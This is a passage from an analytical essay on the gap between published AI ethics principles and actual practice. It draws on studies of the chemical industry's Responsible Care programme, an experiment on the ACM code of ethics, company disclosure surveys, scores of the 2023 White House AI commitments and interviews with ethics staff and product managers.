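In the model, stricter checks can also drive members away from a voluntary scheme, unless there is a penalty for leaving, such as the loss of a grant. Suppose the announcement is worth 100 to the hospital. At the starting point, an empty announcement nets 100 − 50 = 50, so the hospital makes one. With the funder's check, its best option after announcing is to change the work, which nets 100 + 50 − 200 = −50, so it would do better to announce nothing. Mentoring does not have this effect here, because announcing and doing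 the work nets 100 + 50 − 90 = 60.

### What the model leaves out

Some people in real organisations act for reasons other than payoffs. One data scientist may test a model because she believes it is wrong to miss sick patients, and another out of professional pride, because she considers releasing an untested model shoddy work. Counting these motives as part of B would let B explain any behaviour, so the payoff model would predict nothing.

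Ignorance is just as important. The model has one decision-maker who knows whether the policy is in use, but the board of a large hospital may sincerely believe that staff run the tests when they don't. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where each part of a firm responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone choosing it. A bigger penalty does little to close a gap that management doesn't know about.

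Staff may also disagree about what the guidance requires. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems against human trafficking, in law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support. They chose this field because almost everyone in it shares the same purpose, so profit could not easily explain a failure to act on principles. The interviewees often held genuine ethical commitments, but their profession and institution influenced which concerns they noticed and acted on. Some concerns were built into the design of the system, while others were reduced or postponed.

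Technical choices in this field involve the same disagreement. Features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also occur in consensual sex work, and common indicators of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. An investigator may accept false alarms in order to find victims, while somebody who supports survivors may see them as surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Both could sign the same principle on fairness, and each could think the other was ignoring it. Fourteen interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but they are evidence against treating every gap between principle and practice as a deliberate bargain.

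### Responsible Care: a measured case

The best-known test of a voluntary programme comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, launched the programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

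King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme whose ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies had to achieve. For example, a company had to work on continually reducing its waste, but it chose how much, and it could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. NIST's AI framework similarly leaves users to set their own risk tolerance. Each member of the programme assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify the assessment, and the association that ran the programme had never expelled a member for falling short.

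King and Lenox could check results because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. There were only 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

Raw tonnage would have been misleading, so they made two adjustments. First, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for a highly toxic substance like arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. Second, they estimated how much a facility of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted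 by facility size.

The firms that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, and they were dirtier than others in their branch. After joining, they cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they were slower. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 because non-members sped up, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have published a graph of its own falling emissions and credited Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows why that would be wrong.

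The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method detects an effect only in firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. They also noted that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others and so appeared to pollute more at the start. Their models explained little of the year-to-year variation, partly because emissions fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. They measured only toxic releases, although the codes also covered areas such as worker safety and emergency planning.

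King and Lenox read the result as opportunism, with firms gaining the reputation without making the effort. They suggest that membership hid poor performance, because a shared code made clean and dirty firms look alike, and that it served as insurance, because a firm could point to the code after an accident. In the model's terms, joining lowered p and L. But they observed emissions, not practices inside the plants. If members had carried out all 100-odd practices faithfully and the practices did little for emissions, the figures would look the same. The study is strong evidence that joining did not speed up the reduction of pollution, but much weaker evidence about which kind of decoupling was responsible.

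King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with a scheme that seems to have worked, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to police its own safety. According to the political scientist Joseph Rees, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had few members, who competed little with one another, and it was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that voluntary schemes may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders. This hypothesis rests on two cases that differ in many ways, but it fits the model, in which p matters as much as L.

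Informed outsiders would be much harder to find for AI. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate public reporting rules, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many others. Hospitals do not file public annual reports on the errors their AI models make in each group of patients.

### Can empty adoption become real?

Some researchers think symbolic adoption is often an early stage of real adoption. One reason, from Meyer and Rowan's article, is that people who publicly commit to a ceremony may start trying to make it true. Hiring can have the same effect. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that adopted a new budgeting procedure but at first did not follow it. To keep up appearances, the agency needed staff who knew the procedure, and it hired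 people who believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to follow the procedure. Similarly, an AI company that hires ethics researchers to impress journalists may find that the researchers expect to do research and can go to the press if they are prevented.

This is good evidence that maturing can happen, and the mechanism is plausible. But the evidence comes from a single agency, and Ali and colleagues describe companies where constant reorganisation scatters the people who might bring about the change.

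Responsible Care changed as well. In 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the industry's reply to King and Lenox, which was that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Without the empty version there would have been nothing to reform, which is a point in favour of starting with weak commitments.

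But the reform doesn't show that symbolic adoption leads to real practice by itself. More than a decade passed before the industry announced these changes, and by then outsiders had published figures showing that membership made no visible difference. King's account of what makes some programmes better than others includes impartial evaluation, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The new rules are also only a change in policy, and don't establish whether members' pollution then fell faster. If symbolic adoption usually led to real practice, the organisations that endorsed guidance longest ago would be the most likely to follow it today, even after allowing for their size and wealth. The members King and Lenox studied had up to six years and showed no such progress.

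Maclure and Morin-Martel draw a different lesson for AI. They propose an "institutional turn", in which ethicists would work first on how organisations make decisions, backed by binding law. They reject the idea that AI ethics can only be a cover for business as usual, which critics call ethics washing, and the idea that its main purpose is to instil principles in individual practitioners. For the sepsis hospital, the institutional turn might mean less ethics training for analysts and a rule that no model goes live unless someone with the power to refuse it signs off.

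The theories above mostly support Maclure and Morin-Martel on this. An analyst with excellent principles cannot run a test without access to the records, and a signature requirement still applies after the analyst leaves. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews raise a further problem, because well-meaning people in well-designed institutions still have to agree on what counts as harm. A law could settle that for a hospital by specifying which groups to test and how large a gap is acceptable.

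Organisations can also comply symbolically with binding rules, as Edelman's work on the courts suggests. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that American firms were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators were watching them closely. A law that required a hospital only to have an AI policy would give it a reason to write one, but not to open the patient records and run the test.

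## Does reading a professional code change what people decide?

Professional societies write their codes for individuals. An analyst at the sepsis hospital may belong to ACM whatever the hospital's policy is, so ACM's code could in principle change what she does even if her managers only want a policy to announce. A 2018 experiment tested whether the code changed the decisions of students and developers and found no effect, but it was small and tested only one of the ways a code might work.

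### What the codes ask

ACM asks members to take "extraordinary care" over machine learning. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it or not deploy it. They should tell their employer when they lack the expertise for a job, and they should report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, although ACM warns that careless reports can do harm too. These duties are fairly demanding. If the sepsis vendor retrained its model every few months, an analyst who followed ACM's code would ask for a new test after each update and object to using the model without one.

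IEEE (2025), an engineering society with more than 500,000 members, asks for much less on AI. Its code mentions the subject once, in a promise to improve public understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems". Some general clauses also apply to AI work, such as the promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public.

Both societies revise their codes slowly. ACM's Council adopted its current code in June 2018, after a task force had circulated drafts for comment, and the previous update was in 1992. IEEE has to publish a proposed change at least three months before its board votes, and two-thirds of the votes are needed to pass it. IEEE's board added the words on intelligent systems in 2017, so the AI clauses in both codes are older than ChatGPT. ACM (2022) has since issued a separate, more specific statement on algorithmic systems, in which it asks developers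 to do extensive impact assessments before deployment.

### How often the societies punish anyone

ACM receives five to ten complaints a year under its code. According to Communications of the ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023), two to five of these are within scope and have enough evidence to investigate, though a table in the same report lists five to ten investigations. ACM has over 100,000 members, so if the lower figures are right, it investigates about one in every 20,000 to 50,000 members each year. ACM receives about 100 complaints a year under its publication rules, which cover matters like plagiarism.

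Nobody outside ACM can count its sanctions, because it discloses them mostly on a "need to know" basis. The one expulsion the report describes followed an investigation into scientific misconduct that also uncovered a ring of colluding peer reviewers. When a committee proposed telling more people about serious cases, a law firm warned ACM that this carried a significant risk of defamation claims.

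Other societies do publish totals. The American Physical Society's *2025 Ethics Report* (2025) lists 33 complaints for the year, up from 17. The society reads the rise as a sign that members are more willing to speak up. That may be right, and if so, a low number of complaints is poor evidence of good conduct.

IEEE (2022) lists censure, loss of membership grade, suspension and expulsion among its penalties. In IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023), the board announced a five-year suspension under the clause on harassment. IEEE's reporting line accepts reports only about its own business and activities, so a member who learns that her employer is running an untested sepsis model cannot use it to report the employer. IEEE advises members with concerns about an employer to consult the employer or find a lawyer.

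ACM expects members to follow its code in all their professional work, but it can decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in it. ACM also normally asks for complaints within 180 days of the violation, and a hospital could easily take longer to notice that a model misses more cases in one group of patients. IEEE extended its limit from two years to five, according to The Institute (2021).

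In terms of the earlier payoff model, a developer who ignores the machine learning clause faces almost no chance of exposure and almost no loss if exposed. If the code changes how people build AI, it must do so mostly by persuading them.

### The vignette experiment

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of situations and asked what they would do in each.

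The researchers first tried interviews, but found that people might not recall ethical decisions from work or might not want to discuss their own. They turned instead to Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and sorted 82 posts about ethics into six groups, including user data collection, code quality and honesty to customers. They wrote 15 vignettes based on the posts and adapted six from Cleek and Leonard's earlier study of business codes. After testing all 21 on nine graduate students, they kept 11, seven from the posts and four from the earlier study. They favoured vignettes on which the students had disagreed, because people don't need a code to answer an easy question.

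Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version of it with a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

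One vignette resembled the dispute between Waymo and Uber over an engineer who took Waymo's self-driving code home and later joined Uber. In the vignette, a developer is about to miss a deadline and may not take the office computer home. The developer can either copy the data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at the office. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut emissions only when it detected an inspection. Participants had to decide whether they would create software to evade a test.

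| Choice | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the data home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Write the test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. They tracked the students' use of the website, and excluding two who had barely looked at the background material did not change the results. There was room for the code to change answers on the second vignette, since 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the software.

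### What the null result can bear

An experiment of this size could detect only a large effect. On the Volkswagen-like vignette, the share of professionals willing to write the software was 5 percentage points higher with the code than without it, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. The data are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall to a 24-point rise. A fall from 40% to 27% would be an impressive result for a page of text, but the experiment would have missed it about 70% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%, the experiment would have needed about 350 people in each group. Among the students, the largest gap was on collecting user data, where 8 of 29 with the code and 15 of 34 without it picked the first option. Even that gap was not significant.

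The control group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment found that ACM's text had no detectable effect beyond that of a general statement that ethics matters. The study doesn't show how either group would have compared with people who had heard nothing about ethics.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the answers were hypothetical. Participants risked nothing by answering, while refusing a real manager might lose them a promotion. Software engineers at Volkswagen objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. A questionnaire can't show whether a code would have helped them at that point.

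The experiment is also only indirect evidence about AI, because its dilemmas came from ordinary software work. It did not test how someone with ACM's machine learning clause in front of them would handle a 20-point gap in a sepsis model two days before launch. Medical researchers have run trials of ways to change clinicians' habits, but McNamara and colleagues tested one brief exposure to a document, without training or enforcement. Their result is decent evidence that showing people a code once does not have a dramatic effect, but it is not much evidence about anything else.

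They did find one difference, among the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story. None of them would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 students would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if they saw the parallels between their own choices and notorious cases. This is plausible, and it fits the observation in Data & Society's *Ethics Codes* that the most influential codes were responses to scandals, especially in medical and behavioural research. But the study didn't control which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who did may have followed the news more closely or cared more about pollution. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the pattern rests on 63 undergraduates.

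### Studies of business codes

There is much more research on company codes, but the results are not much clearer. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and two that found no significant effect, one of them by Cleek and Leonard. They also cite Susan Harrington's 1996 study of information systems employees, in which codes did little to prevent abuses such as breaking into computer systems and writing viruses, and a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

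Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed 79 studies of business codes in 2008. About a third found that codes worked, about a third found no significant effect, and most of the rest found weak or mixed effects. They attributed the disagreement partly to differing definitions and poor methods.

Even a clear average effect from the earlier studies would be a poor guide to the effect of the ACM code. A company can dismiss an employee who breaks its code and mention the code at every annual review, so those studies tested a stronger intervention than McNamara and colleagues did.

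### What practitioners know about guidance

A code can't influence people who don't know it exists. Before the 2018 experiment, 39 of the 105 professionals (37%) and 24 of the 63 students (38%) knew that ACM had a code.

For AI guidance, the broadest recent figures come from *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), which surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of the 307 who had experience developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with the principle of data protection and privacy, and 89% with transparency and explainability. The least familiar principle was democracy and the rule of law, at 76%.

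Familiarity with actual documents was lower. Between 58% and 62% were at least somewhat familiar with each of the governance initiatives, which included the EU AI Act and NIST's AI framework. On a five-point scale, developers averaged 3.9 for the principles and 2.9 for the initiatives. The initiatives score better measures awareness in the sense used here, because anyone can feel familiar with "privacy" without having read any guidance on it. Respondents without AI development experience were much less familiar with the initiatives, and the gaps were widest for NIST's documents.

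About 68% of the developers said they considered ethics principles "always" or "often" in their work, and 2% said never. Developers who were more familiar with the principles reported considering them more often, by about 0.3 points on the five-point frequency scale for each extra point of familiarity, after controlling for experience and familiarity with the initiatives.

That result may not show that spreading the word works, because the same people supplied both numbers in the same sitting. Someone who wants to appear conscientious will inflate both, and someone who already cares about ethics will both read about it and think about it. The sample probably leans towards people who care, since the least interested are unlikely to finish a long questionnaire on AI ethics. Baldwin and colleagues recruited 276 participants from Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys, and 138 from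 online forums and social media. They excluded another 274 who started the survey but didn't finish it.

The security and quality assurance staff were among the least familiar with the initiatives, which is a problem because in many firms they would do the testing that the guidance calls for. Baldwin and colleagues also describe earlier interviews by Griffin and colleagues, in which developers knew about ethical problems but lacked training and relied on informal advice from coworkers. How much employers let developers act on what they know is a separate problem.

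### Uses other than persuasion

In NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), Murphy-Hill called keeping the ACM code up to date "an admirable thing" and did not conclude that ACM should give it up. Defenders of codes can point to several uses that the experiment didn't test.

Teaching has the most visible support. Communications of the ACM reports that instructors used the 1992 code with students entering the profession. Among many other examples, *ACM Code of Ethics* (Leah, 2020) assigns the code as reading for a university course on social and ethical issues in computing, with the McNamara experiment as optional reading. ACM also supplies worked cases. In one, a researcher, Quinn, links genetic tests, clinical diagnoses and social media posts, all supposedly anonymous, and wants to publish the software. Students work out who could be harmed,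 which principles apply and what Quinn should do instead. This is much closer to how people learn to make decisions than reading a list of principles, so the experiment offers little evidence about it. However, syllabuses show only that teachers use the code, not that their students go on to act differently.

A code might also help someone who wants to say no. An analyst who refuses to sign off a sepsis model can cite her profession's rules and not just her own opinion, and ACM tells members to challenge workplace rules that they judge unethical. ACM and IEEE both forbid retaliation against people who report violations. But ACM can punish a retaliating manager only if the manager is a member, and even then it can't give the analyst her job back. In *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, one member complains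 that the manual of IEEE's ethics committee bars the committee from getting involved in conflicts between employees and employers. This is a single aggrieved account, though it fits the limits of the reporting line. So the code gives a dissenter an argument but very little protection. How often the argument works is unknown and would be hard to find out, since a manager who quietly backs down leaves no record.

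There is better evidence that codes supply wording, at least between societies. According to IITPSA (2021), South Africa's institute for IT professionals, its code is adapted from the one that the International Federation for Information Processing launched in 2020, which was based on ACM's. One text has therefore reached professionals on several continents in a few years. *What is "Ethical AI"? (2023)* argues that people can develop AI ethically by following the existing practice standards of computing and statistics, but those standards help only to the extent that people follow them.

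Employers could copy a clause into a contract or a procedures manual. The reassessment clause would suit the sepsis hospital, though someone would have to replace "frequent" with a number of months. The influence of codes on courts is the most doubtful. Communications of the ACM lists legal issues among the things the 1992 code helped with, but this is the society's account of its own code. Better evidence would be a judgment in which a court used a clause to decide what a competent developer should have done.

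## Do companies act on the AI principles they publish?

Companies can enforce AI guidance in ways that professional societies can't. A developer who ignores her employer's AI principles could in theory lose a bonus or a job, while one who ignores the ACM's code risks almost nothing. To study whether companies use this power, some researchers have read company disclosures and others have interviewed employees. The disclosures cover thousands of companies but include little about daily work, so the evidence about daily work comes from the few dozen people who agreed to be interviewed.

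### What 2,972 companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company Thomson Reuters, worked with UNESCO to turn the agency's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics into a survey for companies. Their report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), presents the first results, which cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors.

Much of the data came from public documents such as annual reports, AI webpages and privacy policies. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, read each company's documents and filled in an answer only where they contained explicit evidence. If a passage needed interpretation, the model stored it in a separate field and left the formal answer as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, although the methodology gives no error rate. Companies could then correct their entries or add to them.

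The researchers took more companies from sectors where they judged that AI posed greater risks to workers, and within each sector they favoured firms with a high market value and many employees. They also let investors nominate companies. The sample is therefore not random, and the figures mostly describe large firms. Smaller ones probably disclose less. Within the sample, 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion had an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth under $2 billion.

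| What the company reports in public | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of its AI | 28% |
| A way to trace a system's ethical effects to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
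| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Strategies and committees are common, but evidence of checks on particular systems is much rarer. The last row matters most for routine practice, because without a register, a list of the models a company uses, nobody can work out what share of them the company has tested. But registers are internal documents that few companies have reason to mention, so 2.7% almost certainly underestimates how many keep one.

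On one page, the share of companies adhering to a framework appears as 28.7% instead of 13%. The higher figure must be an error, because adherence is 34% in communication services, 27% in IT, 24% in finance, 10% in industrials and 3% in energy, and below 15% in most other sectors.

Of the companies that adhere to a framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, which is a binding law, and only 12% cite NIST's voluntary framework. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO infer that companies are much more likely to follow a framework if the law compels them. That is plausible, particularly as nearly half of the companies citing the Act operate outside the EU, but a company that cites the Act may only be stating that it intends to obey the law. Voluntary guidance appears to have reached very few company documents. Three years after NIST published its framework, only about 46 of the 2,972 companies in the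 dataset cite it.

### Scoring the 2023 promises to the White House

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO looked for good practice in general, whether or not a company had promised it. A better test of sincerity is to look for evidence that companies kept specific promises. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including on safety testing, security and research on risks to society. Apple signed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

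In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. They searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 if not. Leaks and press reports did not count, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

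Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Since about half of the final scores are positive, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the 76% agreement rate makes any single score look more reliable than it is. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

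OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Five companies, including Palantir and Stability AI, scored 36.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53%. (The published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, and the scores it lists for each company average 52.5%.)

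Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

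Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but Wang and colleagues also gave the points to the half that made no models producing either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which any company selling a model would do.

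The scores also do not show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the commitments asked. By contrast, the dirtier firms were the ones that joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Either way, membership reflects what kind of company signs. Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before the companies signed, which nobody has.

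### Why silence proves little

Most of these figures count evidence that companies chose to publish. Suppose that a share *p* of companies assess the impact of their AI, and that a share *r* of those companies say so in public. If nobody makes a false claim, the share that appears in the data is

d = p × r.

In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO dataset, the share of companies that report doing assessments, *d*, is 28%. The data cannot show whether 28% of companies do assessments and all of them disclose it, 56% do and half disclose it, or 93% do and 30% disclose it. False claims add further uncertainty. Let *p* be the share of companies that do assessments and *r* the share of those that disclose it. If a share *f* of the companies that do no assessments claim otherwise, then d = p × r + (1 − p) × f. With *p* at 20%, *r* at 80% and *f* at 15%, *d* is again 28%.

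Summaries can easily lose the distinction between not reporting an assessment and not conducting one. The dataset was published with the finding that 72% of companies "do not report conducting" any impact assessment. *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, by the foundation's director of responsible business (Fowler, 2026), says that 72% "do not conduct" any.

Companies can have good reasons to say nothing. A detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights would be useful to thieves. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. (California now requires some disclosure from large developers by law.)

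Still, silence is more suspicious when an AI company has made a public promise to the President and employs people to write about safety. An energy company's failure to mention a model register is almost no evidence either way. At least one company satisfied each of the indicators on weight security, so secrecy can't fully explain the 11 zeros. In 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on safety testing and watermarking but much less on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly matches the scores.

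The same equation complicates any later comparison. The foundation hopes its survey will encourage companies to disclose more. If it does, *r* will rise, and next year's figures will improve even if no company changes its practice.

### Who can hold up a product?

Interviews can show whether companies act on their principles, although only for a few companies at a time. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found that ethics workers at the technology companies it covered mostly had the power to advise, but not to require a change before a launch. One former engineer said that no vice-president was willing to get in the way of somebody's launch over an ethical issue. A director at a large company, who worked outside AI ethics, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and problems rarely surfaced. Academics had criticised that company several times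 for racial bias in its algorithms.

The ethics workers thought the power lay with product managers, who decide what a software team builds and when. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) examined this view in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 product managers in the United States and surveying 303 people in product management roles. About half of those surveyed were product managers in the strict sense, and most were in the US, Britain or Canada. The interviewees thought their job was to uphold standards their leaders had set, rather than to act as gatekeepers. Some, mostly at larger companies, assumed another team had already checked for ethical problems. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved the tool he was using.

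Taken together, the two sets of interviews suggest that responsibility goes round in a circle. Ethics staff try to persuade product managers, who look to senior management for a mandate or assume that ethics staff have dealt with the matter. Everyone involved can be sincere. This pattern is an inference, because the interviews come from different companies, but it fits the finding by Crilly and colleagues that gaps between policy and practice can emerge without anyone choosing them.

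Banks seem to do better on this point. Stephanie Kelley interviewed 49 people who worked directly with AI at 24 banks in 11 countries, according to Smith School of Business' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. All the banks had AI principles, and the interviewees said a particular person or committee was responsible for them. Banks are used to regulators and already had risk departments, whistleblowing lines and conduct rules they could use to apply a new set of principles.

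Kelley identified 11 components that could affect whether organisations put AI principles into practice. Seven also apply to ordinary business codes: communication, management support, training, an ethics office, a way of reporting problems, enforcement and measurement. The other four are adequate data and systems, how AI teams are organised, the involvement of several professions, and technical procedures that accompany the principles.

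The list is a reasonable checklist but weak evidence of what works. Kelley rated a component as important if more than half of the interviewees discussed it, but people can discuss things that make no difference. She found her interviewees by asking AI ethics leaders at the banks to suggest colleagues, who were probably more sympathetic than average.

Even these banks had done little about the components that require the most effort. Only three interviewees, all from different banks, said their employer measured whether staff followed the principles. Staff knew how to report a colleague who misused AI on purpose, but not how to report an honest mistake, such as a lending model that turned out to be unfair to women. About a quarter of the banks had a complete inventory of their AI projects, roughly double the share of financial companies that disclose a model register in the 2026 dataset (about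 13%). The samples are too different for a proper comparison, but the higher share among the banks is what one would expect if companies keep registers without disclosing them.

### Deadlines, rewards and reorganisations

Product teams tended to consult ethics staff late, after they had trained the model, when any serious change would delay a launch date that executives had often promised to investors. According to *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the same suggestions from ethics staff met much less resistance if they arrived while the team was still designing the product. Several interviewees wanted management to make early review compulsory, because otherwise it depended on whether a team happened to ask.

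Pay and promotion also discourage employees from acting on AI principles. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions and rewards depended heavily on shipping products, so anyone who held up a launch without offering a way forward was hurting a colleague's career. No one in Kelley's interviews knew of any reward for following the bank's AI principles. Technology companies also judge teams by a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, which rarely include harm to users. An intern whose job was to make the case for slowing down harmful content had to show that his company would lose more money by not acting than by acting. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

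That is a harsh standard of proof, since product teams don't have to show in advance that a new feature will do no harm. A company could also reverse it without hiring anybody.

Reorganisations do less obvious damage. Ethics workers had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion, which meant knowing which engineer on a team others listened to and not pestering people too often. Every reorganisation scattered those contacts. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects earlier staff had tried. At the banks, the problem was that AI teams were spread out. One manager in Singapore said that his team, the biggest, could write guidelines for the smaller ones but could not enforce them.

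Employees who raise concerns can also put themselves at risk. One ethics worker left the company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day, with no protection. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* may understate or overstate how common this is. The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Those who refused may have had the worst experiences, or they may have been content and had no reason to talk.

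Some workers found ways round these obstacles. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A product manager described a tool in which his colleagues logged each dataset, its licence and how it was collected, and got approval before using it. Compliance staff could look up the record later. This is routine practice in the sense used here, and it works because the record stays with the product even if the team that made it no longer exists.

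### Do principles make any difference to product managers?

The survey by Smith and colleagues provides the most favourable evidence that company principles are associated with action. About 80% of respondents said they had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. The most common were practices that one person can do alone with few resources, and 47% had considered data privacy and acted to protect it. Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, which is deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

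The researchers then estimated how each practice varied with the workplace conditions that respondents reported, controlling for firm size and industry. Where the employer had responsible AI principles, the odds that a respondent had taken responsible AI training were 7.06 times as high as the baseline, and the odds of acting on data privacy were 1.83 times as high. Where the employer had a generative AI policy, the odds of adversarial testing were 14.44 times as high.

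These are odds ratios, and the paper's phrase "fourteen times more likely" overstates the last one. If 20% of people in firms without principles took the training, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 7.06 gives odds of about 1.77, or a probability of 64%. That is a large difference, but it is about three times the 20% share, not seven times.

It also doesn't show that the principles caused the training. As in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, the same people reported both, and someone who has done the training is more likely to know that the company has principles, perhaps because the training covered them. A strong legal department may also lead a firm to adopt both. So the survey is evidence that principles, policies and practices tend to occur together, which counts against the most cynical view, that companies with principles do no more than companies without them.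 It does not show what would happen if a company that does nothing published principles.

Clear incentives were associated with most of the practices but had no statistically significant link to data privacy or transparency measures. Individuals can apparently take these measures without a reward. This fits the interviews, in which conscientious people did what they could by themselves, but work that needed a budget had to wait for management.

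### What managers and auditors can see

Senior managers often do not know how their staff use AI. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and the training company Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about generative AI. Cambridge Network's *New research* reports that these leaders struggled to see how individuals in their own organisations used AI, and that some recognised they had no clear way to verify it. Many also said that training did too little to teach people to question AI output. The interviews can't establish how widespread this is, but the leaders' admission is more credible because it reflects badly on them. It is also a reason to trust companies' disclosures less, since a company can't accurately report practices that its leaders have never checked.

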